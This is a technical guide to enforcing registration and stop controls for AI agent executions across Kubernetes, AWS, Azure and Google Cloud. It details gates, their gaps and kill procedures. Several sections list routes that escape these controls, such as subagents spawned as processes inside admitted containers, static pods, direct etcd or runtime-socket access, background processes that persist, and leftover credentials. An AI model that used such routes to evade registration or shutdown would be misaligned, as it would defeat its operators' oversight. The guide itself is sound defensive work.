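      has(object.metadata.labels) &&
      'registry.example.com/execution' in object.metadata.labels
```

With a binding that denies violations, this check takes an afternoon to set up and catches people who forgot to register. But it checks only that the label is present, so the API server will accept any value a developer types.

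Applying the rule only to pods labelled as agents would defeat it, because users set those labels and can therefore opt out. Kubernetes warns against selecting pods by their own labels for any mandatory check for this reason. The API server has no independent way to tell an agent from a web server, so the company must either require a record for every pod, or require one throughout the namespaces set aside for agents and keep model credentials out of all the others. Requiring a record everywhere is simpler, but it makes most of the cluster's pods depend on the registry even though they run ordinary software unrelated to AI.

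A second rule should cover updates, because users with the right permissions can change labels on a running pod. If the execution ID label changes after admission, the pod loses its connection to its record. The policy can compare the old and new versions of the pod and refuse any update that changes the ID.

### A copy of the registry inside the cluster

The policy needs a list of genuine IDs to check the ID against. CEL policies can read a parameter object, which may be a ConfigMap (a stored set of names and values) or an object of a type the company defines. A service outside the agents' control copies registry records into the cluster, and the policy compares the pod's label with the copy.

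Giving each record its own parameter object fails because, when a binding selects several parameter objects, the API server evaluates the rule against each one and requires every result to be true. With 2,000 records, a pod would have to match all 2,000, so the gate would refuse every pod. A binding can instead name one object, but that name is fixed in the binding and can't vary with the pod's label.

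The list therefore has to go into one object, and the rule becomes

`object.metadata.labels['registry.example.com/execution'] in params.data`

At about 50 bytes an entry, 2,000 IDs need 100 kilobytes, which fits within a ConfigMap's limit of one mebibyte. Keeping the list current is harder. At 50 starts a second, the copying service would rewrite the whole object 50 times a second, sending 5 megabytes of writes to etcd every second even though each start adds only one short ID. Writing once a second cuts this to 100 kilobytes a second, but then each subagent waits up to a second for its ID to appear. The design suits a list that changes a few times a day, such as approved agent definitions, much better than a list of executions. Gatekeeper and Kyverno can look up one object among many, so with either engine the company could keep a separate object for each record.

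Any copy of the records is slightly out of date, which can cause two errors. If a new record hasn't arrived yet, the gate refuses a legitimate subagent, and the launcher can try again. The more serious error occurs when a cancelled record is still in the copy, because the gate then admits a subagent that someone meant to block.

A binding must specify what happens when the parameter object holding the list is missing. With "Allow", the check passes, so deleting the list would let unregistered workloads run. With "Deny", the policy's failure setting applies, which refuses by default. Anyone who can edit the list can register their own agents, so only the copying service should have permission to write to it.

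### A webhook that queries the registry

The strongest of these gates asks the registry itself. The webhook reads the execution ID from the pod, fetches the record and refuses unless the record:

- exists, and has neither expired nor been cancelled;
- names this cluster and namespace;
- specifies the same container image and the same service account (the identity that the pod will use);
- names the account making the request as one that may start this execution.

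The comparison with the requesting account stops anyone else from using a copied ID. It relies on the identity that the API server verified earlier, not on anything the caller wrote in the pod's description.

Two pods could still use the same record, which would leave the second without its own. If the webhook only reads the registry, two requests arriving together would both pass. The company can prevent this without the webhook by requiring each pod's name to be the same as its execution ID. Kubernetes doesn't allow two pods with the same name in one namespace, so the API server will refuse to store the duplicate. A pod's name becomes free again once the pod is gone, so the registry also has to mark the record as used.

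The drawback is that every pod start now depends on the registry. The Kubernetes documentation recommends that webhooks respond within milliseconds. If each lookup takes 10 milliseconds, 50 starts a second keep an average of half a request in progress. If the registry hangs and each call waits for the default 10 seconds, 500 requests accumulate. A one-second timeout would limit that to 50. The webhook's own pods must also be able to start without its approval, or a crash could permanently prevent them from restarting.

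The company can combine these gates. The label policy costs almost nothing, and it stays in force if someone removes the webhook.

### Checking pods and not only what creates them

The gate should check requests to create pods, because starting any workload through the API server eventually produces such a request. People usually create pods indirectly, through a deployment, which describes a pod and how many copies to run. A controller (a program that watches stored objects and acts on them) then creates the pods. Jobs, scheduled jobs and stateful sets do the same for other kinds of software, and add-ons bring further types. A rule that covers only deployments would miss an agent started as a job, and a list of every type would go out of date when an add-on introduced a new one.

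Another reason to cover pods is that a record may expire after the API server checks the deployment, which it does when someone creates or changes it. If a node fails months later, the controller creates a replacement pod, and a rule that covers pods checks the replacement then.

Controllers can also have bugs. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reports one in the StatefulSet controller that let a user with write permissions in one namespace make the controller create a pod in another. Kubernetes has fixed the bug in v1.37.1 and in patches to three older versions. A gate on pods would have looked up the namespace where the pod was going to run, provided that namespace was covered, while a gate that checked only StatefulSets would have looked up the namespace where the user made the request.

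If the policy checks only pods, a developer who creates an unregistered deployment gets no error. The API server accepts the deployment and then refuses its pods, so the developer sees only that nothing starts. A second policy that checks deployments and issues a warning would tell the developer immediately that the deployment is unregistered.

Deployments also make it hard to keep a separate record for each execution. A deployment copies the same labels to all its pods, so ten copies of an agent would share one ID. The request that reaches the webhook would also come from the controller's account, not the developer's. For subagents, the launcher avoids both problems by creating each pod directly. For a long-running agent, the company can write a controller that registers each pod before creating it, or accept one record for the whole deployment. If it accepts one record, the record's stop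 method must be to set the number of copies to zero, because the deployment replaces any pod that an operator deletes.

A container can start in two ways without a request to create a pod. First, someone can add a temporary debugging container to a running pod. Kubernetes treats this as a change to a subresource, a part of the pod with its own address in the API, so the gate's rule must list that subresource as well as "pods". Second, the kubelet can restart a crashed container inside its existing pod without sending any request to the API server. The restarted agent counts as a new execution, but admission control can't check it. The gate should therefore refuse agent pods unless their settings, including any for individual containers, forbid restarts. A crashed subagent then needs a new pod and goes through the gate again.

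### Why the webhook should not write the record

Having the webhook register each pod as it arrives would be convenient, because nobody could forget to register a pod and the launcher would have one less step.

Kubernetes advises against side effects in admission webhooks, meaning changes to anything other than the request being reviewed, because another admission controller may still reject that request. Writing a record to the registry is a side effect. Validating webhooks run in parallel, so one may write the record while another refuses the same pod, and the registry would then list an execution that never started. The same happens with a dry run, which puts a request through admission without storing the result, unless the webhook recognises dry runs and skips the write. Kubernetes requires any webhook with side effects to have a process for cleaning up afterwards.

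One false record does little harm, but when the API server refuses a deployment's pod, the controller keeps retrying, and each attempt could leave another. In an emergency, an operator would then have to work out which of several hundred entries were real.

A more basic objection is that a webhook that writes a record for every pod would never refuse one, because no record would ever be missing. It would produce a useful log of what started, promptly and fairly completely, but nobody would have named an owner or a stop method in advance, or decided that the agent should run.

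The launcher writes the record, and the webhook reads it. A third program watches the cluster's list of pods and adds each pod's node and Kubernetes ID to its record. If no pod appears for a record within about a minute, the program marks that record as never started.

### Protecting the gate from deletion

Policies, bindings and webhook settings are objects in the cluster, so an administrator with the right permissions can delete them. Webhooks and ordinary policies can't prevent this because, according to the Kubernetes project, the API server doesn't apply them to requests that change admission settings. Otherwise, a faulty rule could block its own repair.

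Enforcement also has a gap at startup. A new cluster has no policies until someone creates them, and a cluster recovering from a failure may accept requests before it has loaded its existing policies. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning that designers forget initialisation and recovery applies here almost exactly.

Manifest-based admission control addresses both problems. An administrator puts policies or webhook settings in files on the API server's disk. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the API server loads the files before it accepts requests, and nobody can see or change them through the API. The policies and webhooks also keep working when etcd is unavailable. The feature appeared in v1.36 as an alpha, off by default. In *Kubernetes v1.37*, Sharma, Tineo and colleagues announced its promotion to beta in August 2026.

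That version is still current in early December, since Kubernetes plans to release v1.38 on 16 December. The feature's design document, *KEP-5793*, requires at least two releases of stable use in production, among other conditions, before the feature can be called stable, so promotion to stable in v1.38 is unlikely.

The files can't refer to anything stored in the cluster, which affects the three gates differently:

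| Gate | Can it go in a file? |
|---|---|
| Required label | Yes, but the policy and its binding need names that end in `.static.k8s.io`, like every object in these files |
| Copy of the registry | No, because policies in files can't use parameter objects |
| Webhook | Yes, but only at a web address that works without the cluster's own service network, and with credentials set in advance |

The company can still protect a registration policy that can't be kept in a file. Policies in files, unlike ordinary ones, apply to changes in admission settings. One such policy can refuse any update or deletion of the registration policy and its binding. Another can refuse changes to the list of IDs by any account except the copying service. Adding a more permissive policy doesn't override them, because a request has to pass every policy that applies to it.

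Each API server reads its own files, and Kubernetes doesn't keep them consistent. If a cluster has three API servers and one lacks the file, about a third of requests will skip the check, assuming requests are spread evenly. Kubernetes publishes a fingerprint of each server's files so that administrators can spot differences. An invalid file stops an API server from starting. If a file becomes invalid while the server is running, the server logs the error and keeps the previous rules, so an administrator who makes a typo while tightening a rule may believe the new rule is in force.

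Anyone who can write to the API server's disk can still change the gate, but that is usually a much smaller group than the cluster's administrators. On a managed cluster, a cloud provider runs the API server, so customers normally can't reach its disk and must wait for the provider to offer the feature.

Files can't extend startup protection to stored objects, because admission control checks only requests. If the company restores etcd from a backup, the pods in the backup return without a request, and the kubelets start them. After a restore, the company should compare the list of pods with the registry before letting agents resume work.

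### Routes that skip admission

Some ways of running a container never involve a request that admission control can check. Kubernetes documents four kinds, along with measures to restrict them:

| Route | Why admission control doesn't apply | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Static pods | The kubelet reads pod descriptions from a folder or web address and runs them itself | Turn the feature off where a node doesn't need it; restrict and audit access to the folder or address and to the kubelet's settings |
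| The kubelet's own API | Requests go straight to the node, including requests to run commands in existing containers | Require authentication; accept connections only from trusted addresses; grant narrow permissions on nodes |
| etcd | Someone who writes to the database directly can create workloads | Protect its keys; use a certificate authority that serves nothing else; restrict network access |
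| The container runtime socket | This local connection on each node can start containers without Kubernetes | Limit it to the node's root user; stop pods from mounting it; restrict logins to nodes |

All four require access to a node, a powerful credential or a poorly protected network port. Developers shouldn't have these, but an agent could acquire them if its pod has too much access to the node's files. The admission gate can help by refusing agent pods that mount folders from the node. The registration gate therefore depends partly on ordinary security rules unrelated to registration.

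Direct requests to the kubelet or etcd also don't appear in Kubernetes' audit log. A company that uses that log to find what its gate missed therefore needs a separate source as well, such as a list of running containers from each node.

The kubelet normally creates a mirror pod for each static pod, an entry in the API server that makes the static pod visible to administrators. The mirror pod does go through admission. If the gate refuses it because the workload is unregistered, the static pod still runs on the node, but administrators can't see it through the API server.

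It is therefore better to admit mirror pods and raise an alarm about any that lack a record. This exception should be narrow. Mirror pods carry a standard annotation, but the Kubernetes documentation describes ignoring pods based on their annotations as a security risk and suggests confining static pods to particular namespaces. The policy can also check that the request came from a node's account. Static pods often can't be turned off everywhere, because many clusters run the API server as one.

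### Processes inside an admitted container

Once the kubelet has started a container, the program inside it can start other programs without going through the API server, so no admission rule can block them. If the orchestrator ran its subagents as processes in its own container, the cluster would show one registered pod, which at peak would contain about 2,000 unregistered subagents.

Approving a container also doesn't determine what it will do. An image may contain only a general-purpose language such as Python, and the agent can be downloaded later. Admission control can refuse a request to open a command session in a running container if the request goes through the API server, but it doesn't check the commands typed during the session.

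The launcher is the main remedy, but the orchestrator needs a reason to use it. If the orchestrator's container holds credentials for models and tools, subagents inside it can use them to work without registering. To prevent this, the company can issue those credentials only to registered executions and keep the orchestrator's own credentials too limited for its subagents' work. A subagent inside the container can then start but do very little.

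## Refusing unregistered resources across cloud accounts

The gate in the cluster can't stop a developer who rents a virtual machine in one of the company's three cloud accounts and starts an agent there. The large cloud providers let customers set rules above the level of a single account, and some of these rules can block the creation of a machine or function that has no registration ID. They work much like admission control, but they compare a request with values written in the rule and don't query a registry, so by themselves they can't verify that an ID is genuine.

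### Why account administrators can't override the rule

AWS lets a company join its accounts into an organisation. The management account runs it, and the others are member accounts. Member accounts can be grouped into organisational units, which can contain further units, all under a root. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has management groups that contain subscriptions, which contain resource groups. Google Cloud has an organisation, folders and projects.

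An administrator of an AWS account can normally grant themselves any permission in it, but a service control policy (SCP) can limit what those permissions allow. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an SCP grants no permissions and only sets the maximum available in an account. Both the SCPs and the account's own rules must allow an action, so an administrator with rights to every action still can't take one that an SCP denies. SCPs also restrict a member account's root user, its most powerful login. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, a denial at any level applies to every account below it, whatever other policies allow. The same guide includes a rule that stops member accounts from leaving the organisation, which would otherwise let them escape its SCPs.

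Azure is similar. Microsoft calls Azure Policy an "explicit deny system", which means that if one rule denies a resource, a more permissive rule lower down can't allow it.

Google Cloud needs more care because a project can turn off an on/off rule that its parent folder turns on. The custom rules described below behave as on/off rules, so anyone who can set organisation policies on a project can disable the gate there. Only a central team should hold the Organization Policy Administrator role.

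### AWS: conditions on request tags

A tag is a name and value attached to a cloud resource. Someone launching a virtual machine on AWS can include tags in the request, and an SCP can refuse the request if a particular tag is missing. The rule below adapts one from AWS's *Example SCPs for tagging resources* and adds a statement for serverless functions:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
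    {
      "Sid": "RefuseUnregisteredMachine",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
      "Condition": {
        "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/registration-id": "true" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "RefuseUnregisteredFunction",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "lambda:CreateFunction",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
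        "Null": { "aws:RequestTag/registration-id": "true" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The `Null` condition is true when the request has no `registration-id` tag. AWS checks it while deciding whether to authorise the request, before it creates anything. Suppose the company attaches the rule to the root, and two callers each ask for a machine in the second account:

| Step | Refused request | Allowed request |
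|---|---|---|
| Caller | A developer with full administrator rights | The company's deployment service |
| Tags in the request | None | `registration-id = r-48213` |
| The account's own permissions | Allow the launch | Allow the launch |
| First statement of the SCP | The tag is missing, so the denial applies | The tag is present, so the denial doesn't apply |
| Result | AWS returns an error and creates no machine | AWS creates the machine with its tag |

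As with the label rule in the cluster, the developer could then add `registration-id = test` and get a machine.

Listing the valid IDs in the SCP isn't practical. According to Towards the Cloud, a website about AWS, the limit for an SCP has been 10,240 characters since May 2026, which is enough for about 200 IDs of 50 characters each. A longer list can't be split across several SCPs that deny unlisted IDs, because each SCP would refuse the IDs that appear only in the others.

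AWS also has tag policies, which can restrict a tag to certain values and spellings. But AWS's *Enforce tagging consistency* warns that these basic rules don't stop anyone from creating a resource without the tag, and recommends SCPs for that. Tag policies are better suited to short, stable lists, such as cost centres, than to IDs that change every day.

In November 2025, AWS's *Validate and enforce required tags in CloudFormation, Terraform and Pulumi* (2025) announced that tag policies could require a tag. The three products in the title create cloud resources from files that describe them. The check runs as part of their deployments, so a developer who calls AWS directly bypasses it. For CloudFormation, AWS's *Enforce "Required tag key" with IaC* says that an administrator must also activate the check in every account and region, and can set it to warn or to block. The check can tell developers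 early that they have forgotten to register, but the SCP is still needed to refuse unregistered resources.

### Azure: the deny effect

Azure Policy rules have a condition and an effect. For this gate, the condition is that the resource is a virtual machine or function app and that `tags['registration-id']` doesn't exist, and the effect is "deny". Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics* gives the order of events when someone asks to create or update a resource:

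1. Azure finds every rule assigned to that part of the organisation.
2. It applies the rules that alter the request, for example by adding a tag.
3. It evaluates the deny rules.
4. If none of them refuses, it passes the request to the service that creates the resource.

A refused caller gets a 403 error. HashiCorp's *Azure policy blocks Terraform apply while via the Azure Portal it works* shows one with the code `RequestDisallowedByPolicy`, so the developer can see that a policy, rather than a missing permission, caused the refusal.

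The second step can defeat the gate. Azure has a built-in rule that adds a tag with a default value to any request that lacks it. If someone applied that rule to `registration-id`, every request would have the tag before the deny rule ran, so the gate would never refuse anything.

A deny rule can check more than a request's tags. Microsoft's *Azure Policy definition structure policy rule* also lists the resource's name, type, location and many of its settings, along with the identity of the caller and the application that sent the request. If a function in the rule produces an error, Azure refuses the request, so a badly written rule tends to block legitimate work.

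Azure also checks updates. A request that changes only tags still goes through the rules that inspect tags, so the deny rule should refuse an attempt to remove the registration tag. The rule doesn't stop someone from replacing one ID with another.

An administrator can deliberately leave resources outside the rule by excluding part of the organisation from an assignment or by granting an exemption, which a later section discusses. Microsoft requires anyone creating an exemption to have permission on both the rule's assignment and the resource. The company should therefore assign the rule at a management group, where a subscription's owner has no rights over the assignment.

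### Google Cloud: custom constraints

A custom constraint is a condition written in CEL, the language that Kubernetes policies use. An organisation policy then puts it into force on the organisation, a folder or a project. Google Cloud's *Custom constraints* includes an example that requires a label on each new virtual machine, and the registration version is

`'registration_id' in resource.labels`

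with the action "allow", which refuses every request that doesn't meet the condition. Google Cloud checks it when someone creates a resource and, if the constraint covers updates, when someone changes one. The condition can use fields such as the machine's labels, type, network and accelerators. The caller's identity isn't among the fields listed for virtual machines.

According to Google Cloud's *Create custom constraints*, a condition can have at most 1,000 characters, which leaves even less room for a list of IDs than AWS offers. A new policy can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. If someone deletes the constraint, the policies that use it still exist, but Google Cloud ignores them, so an administrator looking at the list of policies might think the gate was still working.

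Google Cloud's tags are better for registration than its labels. A label can hold any text its author types, but according to Google Cloud's *Tags overview*, someone must create a tag value before anyone can attach it to a resource. Creating values and attaching them require different roles. If only the registry can create values for the registration tag, a developer can't make one up.

A constraint can make the tag mandatory with `resource.hasDirectTagKey`. This function ignores inherited tags, so tagging a folder doesn't satisfy the rule for the resources inside it. The company can also control who may attach each tag value, which makes it harder to use another team's ID.

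Of the three providers' checks, this one comes closest to verifying a record, but it doesn't scale to short-lived agents. Google Cloud's *Creating and managing tags* gives a limit of 1,000 values per tag. If each of the example company's subagents needed its own value, the orchestrator would use up all 1,000 in 20 seconds at peak. The limit would be enough for a few hundred long-lived machines. Google Cloud supports mandatory tags on virtual machines but doesn't list serverless functions as a supported type. Functions would need a label constraint instead, if their fields allow one. Google Cloud's *Services that support custom constraints* warns that not every attribute is available.

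### What these rules miss

SCPs don't apply to the management account, so if it is one of the company's three accounts, the rule covers only the other two. The company would do better to open a fourth account that manages the organisation and runs no workloads. Very few people should have access to that account, because someone there can turn SCPs off. AWS then detaches every SCP, and turning the feature back on doesn't reattach them.

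SCPs also don't apply to service-linked roles, the identities that some AWS services use to act for a customer. AWS's automatic scaling service launches machines under such a role, so those machines can lack an ID. The company can narrow this gap by requiring the tag on requests to create a scaling group. Identities from accounts outside the organisation are exempt too, but they can use only what the company has shared with them.

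Scaling tools that use ordinary roles cause the opposite problem. The rule applies to all virtual machines, whether or not they will run an agent. If the company's cluster runs on virtual machines and a tool adds more at busy times, AWS will refuse any without an ID, and new subagents will have nowhere to run. Those machines therefore need records too, even before an agent starts on them.

Some resources can't have a tag at the moment of creation. AWS's example tag rule for secrets (stored passwords and keys) stops CloudFormation from creating any, because CloudFormation creates a secret first and tags it afterward. Some Azure resource types don't support tags. For types without tags, the company can limit who may create them instead.

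A rule that names two actions also misses every other service that can run code. AWS starts each organisation with a policy that allows all services, and the company can replace it with one that allows only a list of the services it uses. AWS will then refuse a new service until someone adds it to the list. This doesn't help when a service already on the list gains a new way to run agents, as AgentCore did in 2026.

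Tags can change after creation, so an AWS user with tagging rights could delete or replace a machine's registration ID and break the link to its record. AWS publishes an SCP that blocks adding, changing or deleting tags on a machine that already has a compliant tag. AWS's *Grant permission to tag Amazon EC2 resources during creation* shows how to let someone tag a machine while launching it but not afterwards. Functions have their own tagging actions and need a separate policy statement.

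Resources that existed before the rule keep running. Azure marks them as non-compliant and re-evaluates them every 24 hours. On AWS, the company has to look for them itself. AWS's *Evaluating organization-wide compliance* notes that untagged resources don't appear as non-compliant in the compliance report. A search for `tag:none` finds resources with no tags at all, but a machine with a cost-centre tag and no registration ID needs a more specific search.

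Starting a stopped virtual machine is a new execution but doesn't create a resource, so a rule on resource creation doesn't cover it. The company can write a second rule for the start action that checks the tag already on the machine. The tag shows only that the machine once had an ID, so the rule should also limit who may start machines.

### From a required tag to a verified record

With a required tag, the provider knows only that somebody filled in a field. Verified registration means that something has looked up the ID and found a valid record for this particular resource. To get that on AWS, the company can let only one deployment role create machines and functions, and give the role to a small service that consults the registry. (A role is an identity that a person or program can take on temporarily.) Creating an agent's machine then works like this:

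1. A developer asks the registry for a record and supplies the owner, the program, the target account and the stop method.
2. The registry writes the record and issues a random ID.
3. The developer sends the ID to the deployment service.
4. The service looks up the record, as the cluster's webhook does, checks it against the developer, program and account, and marks it as used.
5. The service creates the machine with the ID as a tag, then adds AWS's own ID for the machine to the record.

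If the ID is `test`, the service refuses at the fourth step. If the developer skips the service and calls AWS directly, this additional SCP statement refuses:

```json
{
  "Sid": "OnlyTheDeploymentRoleCreates",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "ec2:RunInstances",
    "lambda:CreateFunction",
    "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agent-deployer"
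    }
  }
}
```

Without the third action, a developer could replace the code of a registered function and run a different agent under the old record. The tag rule can't prevent this because a code update doesn't include tags.

The gate now depends on who can use the deployment role. An account administrator could normally edit the role to let themselves assume it, or create a role with the same name in an account that lacks one. Another SCP can prevent both by barring everyone outside the central team from creating or changing the role. The deployment service should run where no agent can reach its credentials.

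On Azure, a deny rule can likewise refuse requests from any application except the deployment service. Google Cloud's constraints on virtual machines can't use the caller's identity, so the company has to control creation through permissions. It should give only the deployment service the right to create machines, and keep project administrators from granting that right to others.

These checks apply when someone creates or changes a function, so a registered function can later run thousands of times without going through them again.

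## Serverless functions and other short-lived executions

AWS Lambda is a service for serverless functions. A developer supplies a function's code and settings once, and AWS then runs the function for each event, such as a new file, a queued message or a request from another program. Each run is called an invocation. If the example company moved its subagents to Lambda, its creation gate would register one function, but an operator may need to stop individual invocations, and there could be up to 180,000 of them an hour.

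### How a function runs

When an event arrives and no environment is free, Lambda prepares a new one, an isolated space with its own memory and temporary files. According to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*, Lambda downloads the code and runs the initialisation part, which loads libraries and opens connections. It then calls the handler, the code that processes a single event. When the handler finishes, Lambda freezes the environment and keeps it for a while. If another event arrives meanwhile, Lambda thaws the environment and calls the handler again without repeating the initialisation.

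An environment is a poor unit to register because it can serve many invocations before Lambda discards it, and Lambda sometimes prepares one before any event arrives. On Lambda Managed Instances, a version of Lambda that runs on machines in the customer's account, one environment can serve several invocations at once.

If a background process is unfinished when an invocation ends, it resumes when Lambda reuses the environment. An agent left running in the background could therefore continue during a later invocation, under that invocation's record. Before it returns, the handler should end any processes it started.

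An AWS Lambda invocation times out after 3 seconds by default. The maximum for ordinary functions was 15 minutes from 2018 until November, when AWS raised it to 30 minutes, as InfoQ's *AWS Lambda Doubles Its Timeout to 30 Minutes* (2026) reports. Some invocations on Managed Instances can run for up to 90 minutes, according to AWS's *Configure Lambda Event Function timeout*.

### What AWS records, and when

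CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the creation of a function by default but not its invocations. To log invocations, which AWS classes as "data events", customers have to turn on data event logging and pay extra. Each entry then shows who invoked the function, from which address and with what software, according to AWS's *How do I see who invoked my Lambda function?* A company that turns this on after an incident won't get entries for earlier invocations. CloudTrail's entry for a new function also omits the code and environment variables, so the registry should keep its own fingerprint of the code.

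The function's own log records the start and end of each invocation, with a request ID, the function's version, the duration and the memory used, but it doesn't identify the caller. The request ID doesn't always identify a single run, either. If a function returns an error after an asynchronous invocation (one where the caller doesn't wait for the result), Lambda retries it twice by default, and AWS indicates that the retries keep the same request ID. A registry keyed on this ID could merge three runs into one record, which is another reason for the registry to issue its own IDs.

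According to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers its entries about five minutes after a call on average, but doesn't guarantee that time. By then, a 40-second subagent would have ended about four minutes and 20 seconds earlier. With a 30-minute invocation, there would still be about 25 minutes to act.

Configuration inventories, such as AWS's auto-detection or Azure's daily re-evaluation of resources, can be slower still. Even an instant inventory would list only the function, not its invocations.

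AWS publishes a count of the invocations in progress for each function. If the count stays at 2,000 while the registry shows 1,900 open records, about 100 invocations are probably unregistered. The count can't identify them, but it gives the company an independent check on its registry.

### Registering the function with a limit

The design with the least overhead registers only the function and caps how many invocations can run at once. Lambda calls this cap reserved concurrency. The orchestrator's subagents would need a cap of 2,000. The default quota for a whole account in one region is 1,000. According to AWS's *Configuring reserved concurrency for an Event Function*, AWS keeps 100 of any quota for functions without a reservation, so the company would have to request a quota of at least 2,100.

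With this design, the operator knows that at most 2,000 subagents are running, but not which ones, who started them or what they are working on. The cap also doesn't limit the total over time, since new subagents can replace finished ones. But the design adds no delay and puts no load on the registry. It suits subagents that the operator would only stop together, such as those reading public web pages.

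The record should include the cap and the time limit, because they determine how much can run at once and for how long. The rule that only the deployment service may change code should also cover these two settings.

Creating a separate Lambda function for each subagent would give each subagent its own record at creation, but Lambda can't create functions fast enough. Creating and deleting 50 functions a second would take 100 management requests a second. AWS's *Lambda quotas* lists a limit of 15 a second across nearly all management operations combined, which AWS won't raise.

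### Requiring a token at the first step

The company can register each invocation by having the launcher write a record and put a single-use token in the event it sends to the function. The handler first presents this token to the registry and exits if the registry rejects it.

The check has to be in the handler because initialisation code runs only in new environments, which AWS says typically account for under 1% of invocations. If the registry answers in 10 milliseconds, the check adds almost nothing to the run time of a 40-second subagent, but it makes a 20-millisecond function take 50% longer.

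The company also needs to decide how to handle retries, because a retry presents the token that the failed run already used and the registry refuses it. The company can turn retries off or have the registry write a new record linked to the failed run. AWS also warns that Lambda may deliver the same event more than once even when nothing has gone wrong. In that case, refusing the duplicate is usually right.

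Events that come directly from a queue or a file store have no token because they bypass the launcher. The company can route these events through the launcher, which adds a component to every trigger, or the handler can request a record when it starts, which means the invocation briefly runs without one.

The main weakness is that the function's developer can leave the check out. In November 2026 AWS announced customer-managed runtimes, which let a company package the software that runs its functions' code and update it centrally. The company could put the check in that runtime, if its deployment service rejected functions that used any other runtime.

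### Withholding credentials until the invocation has a record

A stronger design doesn't depend on the developer's code. The function's role gets permission only to contact a credential service. That service finds or writes the invocation's record, then returns short-lived credentials for the models and tools that the subagent needs. An invocation that skips this step still runs, but it can't place an order or call a model. Some sandbox products have features that could help. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Sandboxes Reach General Availability, Giving AI Agents Persistent Isolated Environments* (2026) lists secure credential injection among the additions to Cloudflare's isolated environments for agents.

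Reused environments weaken this design because the next invocation can use credentials left in memory or in a temporary file. If the credentials last two minutes and the first subagent finishes after 40 seconds, an unregistered invocation in the same environment could use them for another 80 seconds. The service should cancel credentials when an invocation ends. Extensions, the add-on programs that run beside a function, share its credentials, so the company has to trust them too.

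The other drawback is that every subagent now depends on the credential service, which has to issue 50 sets of credentials a second at peak. That dependence is worth accepting for the subagents that can place orders, but the cap is probably enough for the web readers.

### Stopping a function

Lambda has no operation that ends one ordinary invocation. The operator has to act on the function, its role or its triggers:

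| Action | New invocations | Invocations already running |
|---|---|---|
| Set reserved concurrency to zero | None run until someone removes the limit | Continue until they finish or reach their time limit |
| Deny the role its permissions | Can start, but AWS refuses their calls | Their calls to AWS fail once the change has spread |
| Remove the triggers | Those triggers start no more, but other callers still can | Continue |
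| Shorten the time limit | The new limit applies | Keep the old limit |

The operator should set concurrency to zero first. If the operator denies the role first, subagents will fail with errors, and Lambda may retry them, starting new executions.

A caller that doesn't wait for a result may not notice the shutdown. theburningmonk's *Here is one of the most misunderstood aspects of AWS Lambda* points out that such a call still succeeds when concurrency is zero. According to AWS, Lambda sends these new events to a dead-letter queue (a store for events it couldn't process) or another failure destination, if the company has configured one. Events that were already waiting can stay in Lambda's own queue for up to six hours. At 50 starts a second, a ten-minute shutdown could leave 30,000 events unprocessed. The operator should decide what to do with them before lifting the concurrency limit or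 replaying the stored ones.

Denying the role is more useful against long invocations than short ones. For the looping AgentCore agent described earlier, the change took 30 to 60 seconds to spread, and many 40-second subagents would finish in that time. Denying the role also affects every function that shares it, and doesn't stop a function from using a key for a model provider outside AWS. The operator should leave the permission to write logs in place, or the function will stop recording what it does.

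Removing triggers can take longer than expected because customers must remove some through Lambda and others in the service that calls the function, according to AWS's *DeleteFunction*. Customers still have to do this if they delete the function, and AWS can't restore a deleted function.

Only the time limit is guaranteed to end an invocation that doesn't respond to anything else. With a two-minute limit, the last subagent ends within two minutes of the zero taking effect. If a developer chose 30 minutes to be safe, the operator may have to wait that long. However, AWS warns that setting the limit close to a function's average duration makes unexpected timeouts more likely.

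Functions can end sooner if their code checks for a stop signal. Remotion's documentation for *cancelRenderOnLambda()* describes this for video rendering. Each function checks once a second if the developer enabled cancellation when starting the job. At that rate, 2,000 running subagents would make 2,000 checks a second. The check should be in the code around the model so that the model can't ignore it.

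An operator may also have to stop subagents twice. AWS's *Test cancellation workflow* describes a load-testing tool in which one function launches tasks and another cancels them. If the launching function is still running after the first cancellation, it launches more tasks, so the tool cancels again once that function has finished. An orchestrator on Lambda would cause the same problem. The operator should block new orchestrator invocations, wait for the current one to end, and then stop any remaining subagents.

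### Executions that pause

Lambda's durable functions save their progress and can wait without using any compute. AWS (2025) introduced them for uses that include AI workflows, and says that one durable execution can consist of many invocations and last up to a year. The company running the agent should register the durable execution as a whole and keep its record open during the waits, because a search for running programs would miss an agent that is due to resume next month.

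Unlike ordinary invocations, durable executions have their own stop operation. According to AWS, *StopDurableExecution* terminates any operations in progress, and the execution can't resume. The default quota in most regions is 300 stops a second, enough to stop 2,000 executions in about seven seconds.

Managed sandboxes are also easier to stop individually. In June 2026 AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs, small virtual machines for running code written by users or AI. Customers can start, suspend, resume and terminate each one by request, within a total life of eight hours. The launcher can write a record and then start the machine, much as it does with a pod. But the default quota is 5 starts a second, a tenth of what the orchestrator needs. The default for terminations is 10 a second, so stopping 2,000 machines would take 200 seconds, and most of the subagents would finish first. AWS can raise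 both quotas.

A customer can also set these machines to suspend when idle and resume automatically. An automatic resume doesn't go through the launcher, so the company should either turn off automatic resume or keep the record open while the machine is suspended. This matters more for longer-lived sandboxes. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that sessions on AgentCore's rented machines can last 14 days and include several agents.

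### Scheduled jobs, build pipelines and notebooks

Like a function, a scheduled job is created once, and each run is a new execution. A schedule can also start something without using a function. AWS reports that its scheduler can now call 619 more operations directly, and that its workflow service, Step Functions, can run an agent's reasoning as a built-in step. A gate on functions covers neither these direct calls nor these workflow steps, so the company also has to control who may create schedules and workflows.

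Build pipelines run commands from a file in a code repository, often whenever the code changes. Anyone who can edit that file can add a command that starts an agent, and the pipeline may hold credentials for deploying software. Many pipeline services can give each run a signed identity that it can exchange for short-lived credentials. The company can create the record during that exchange, including the run's ID and listing the service's cancel operation as the stop method.

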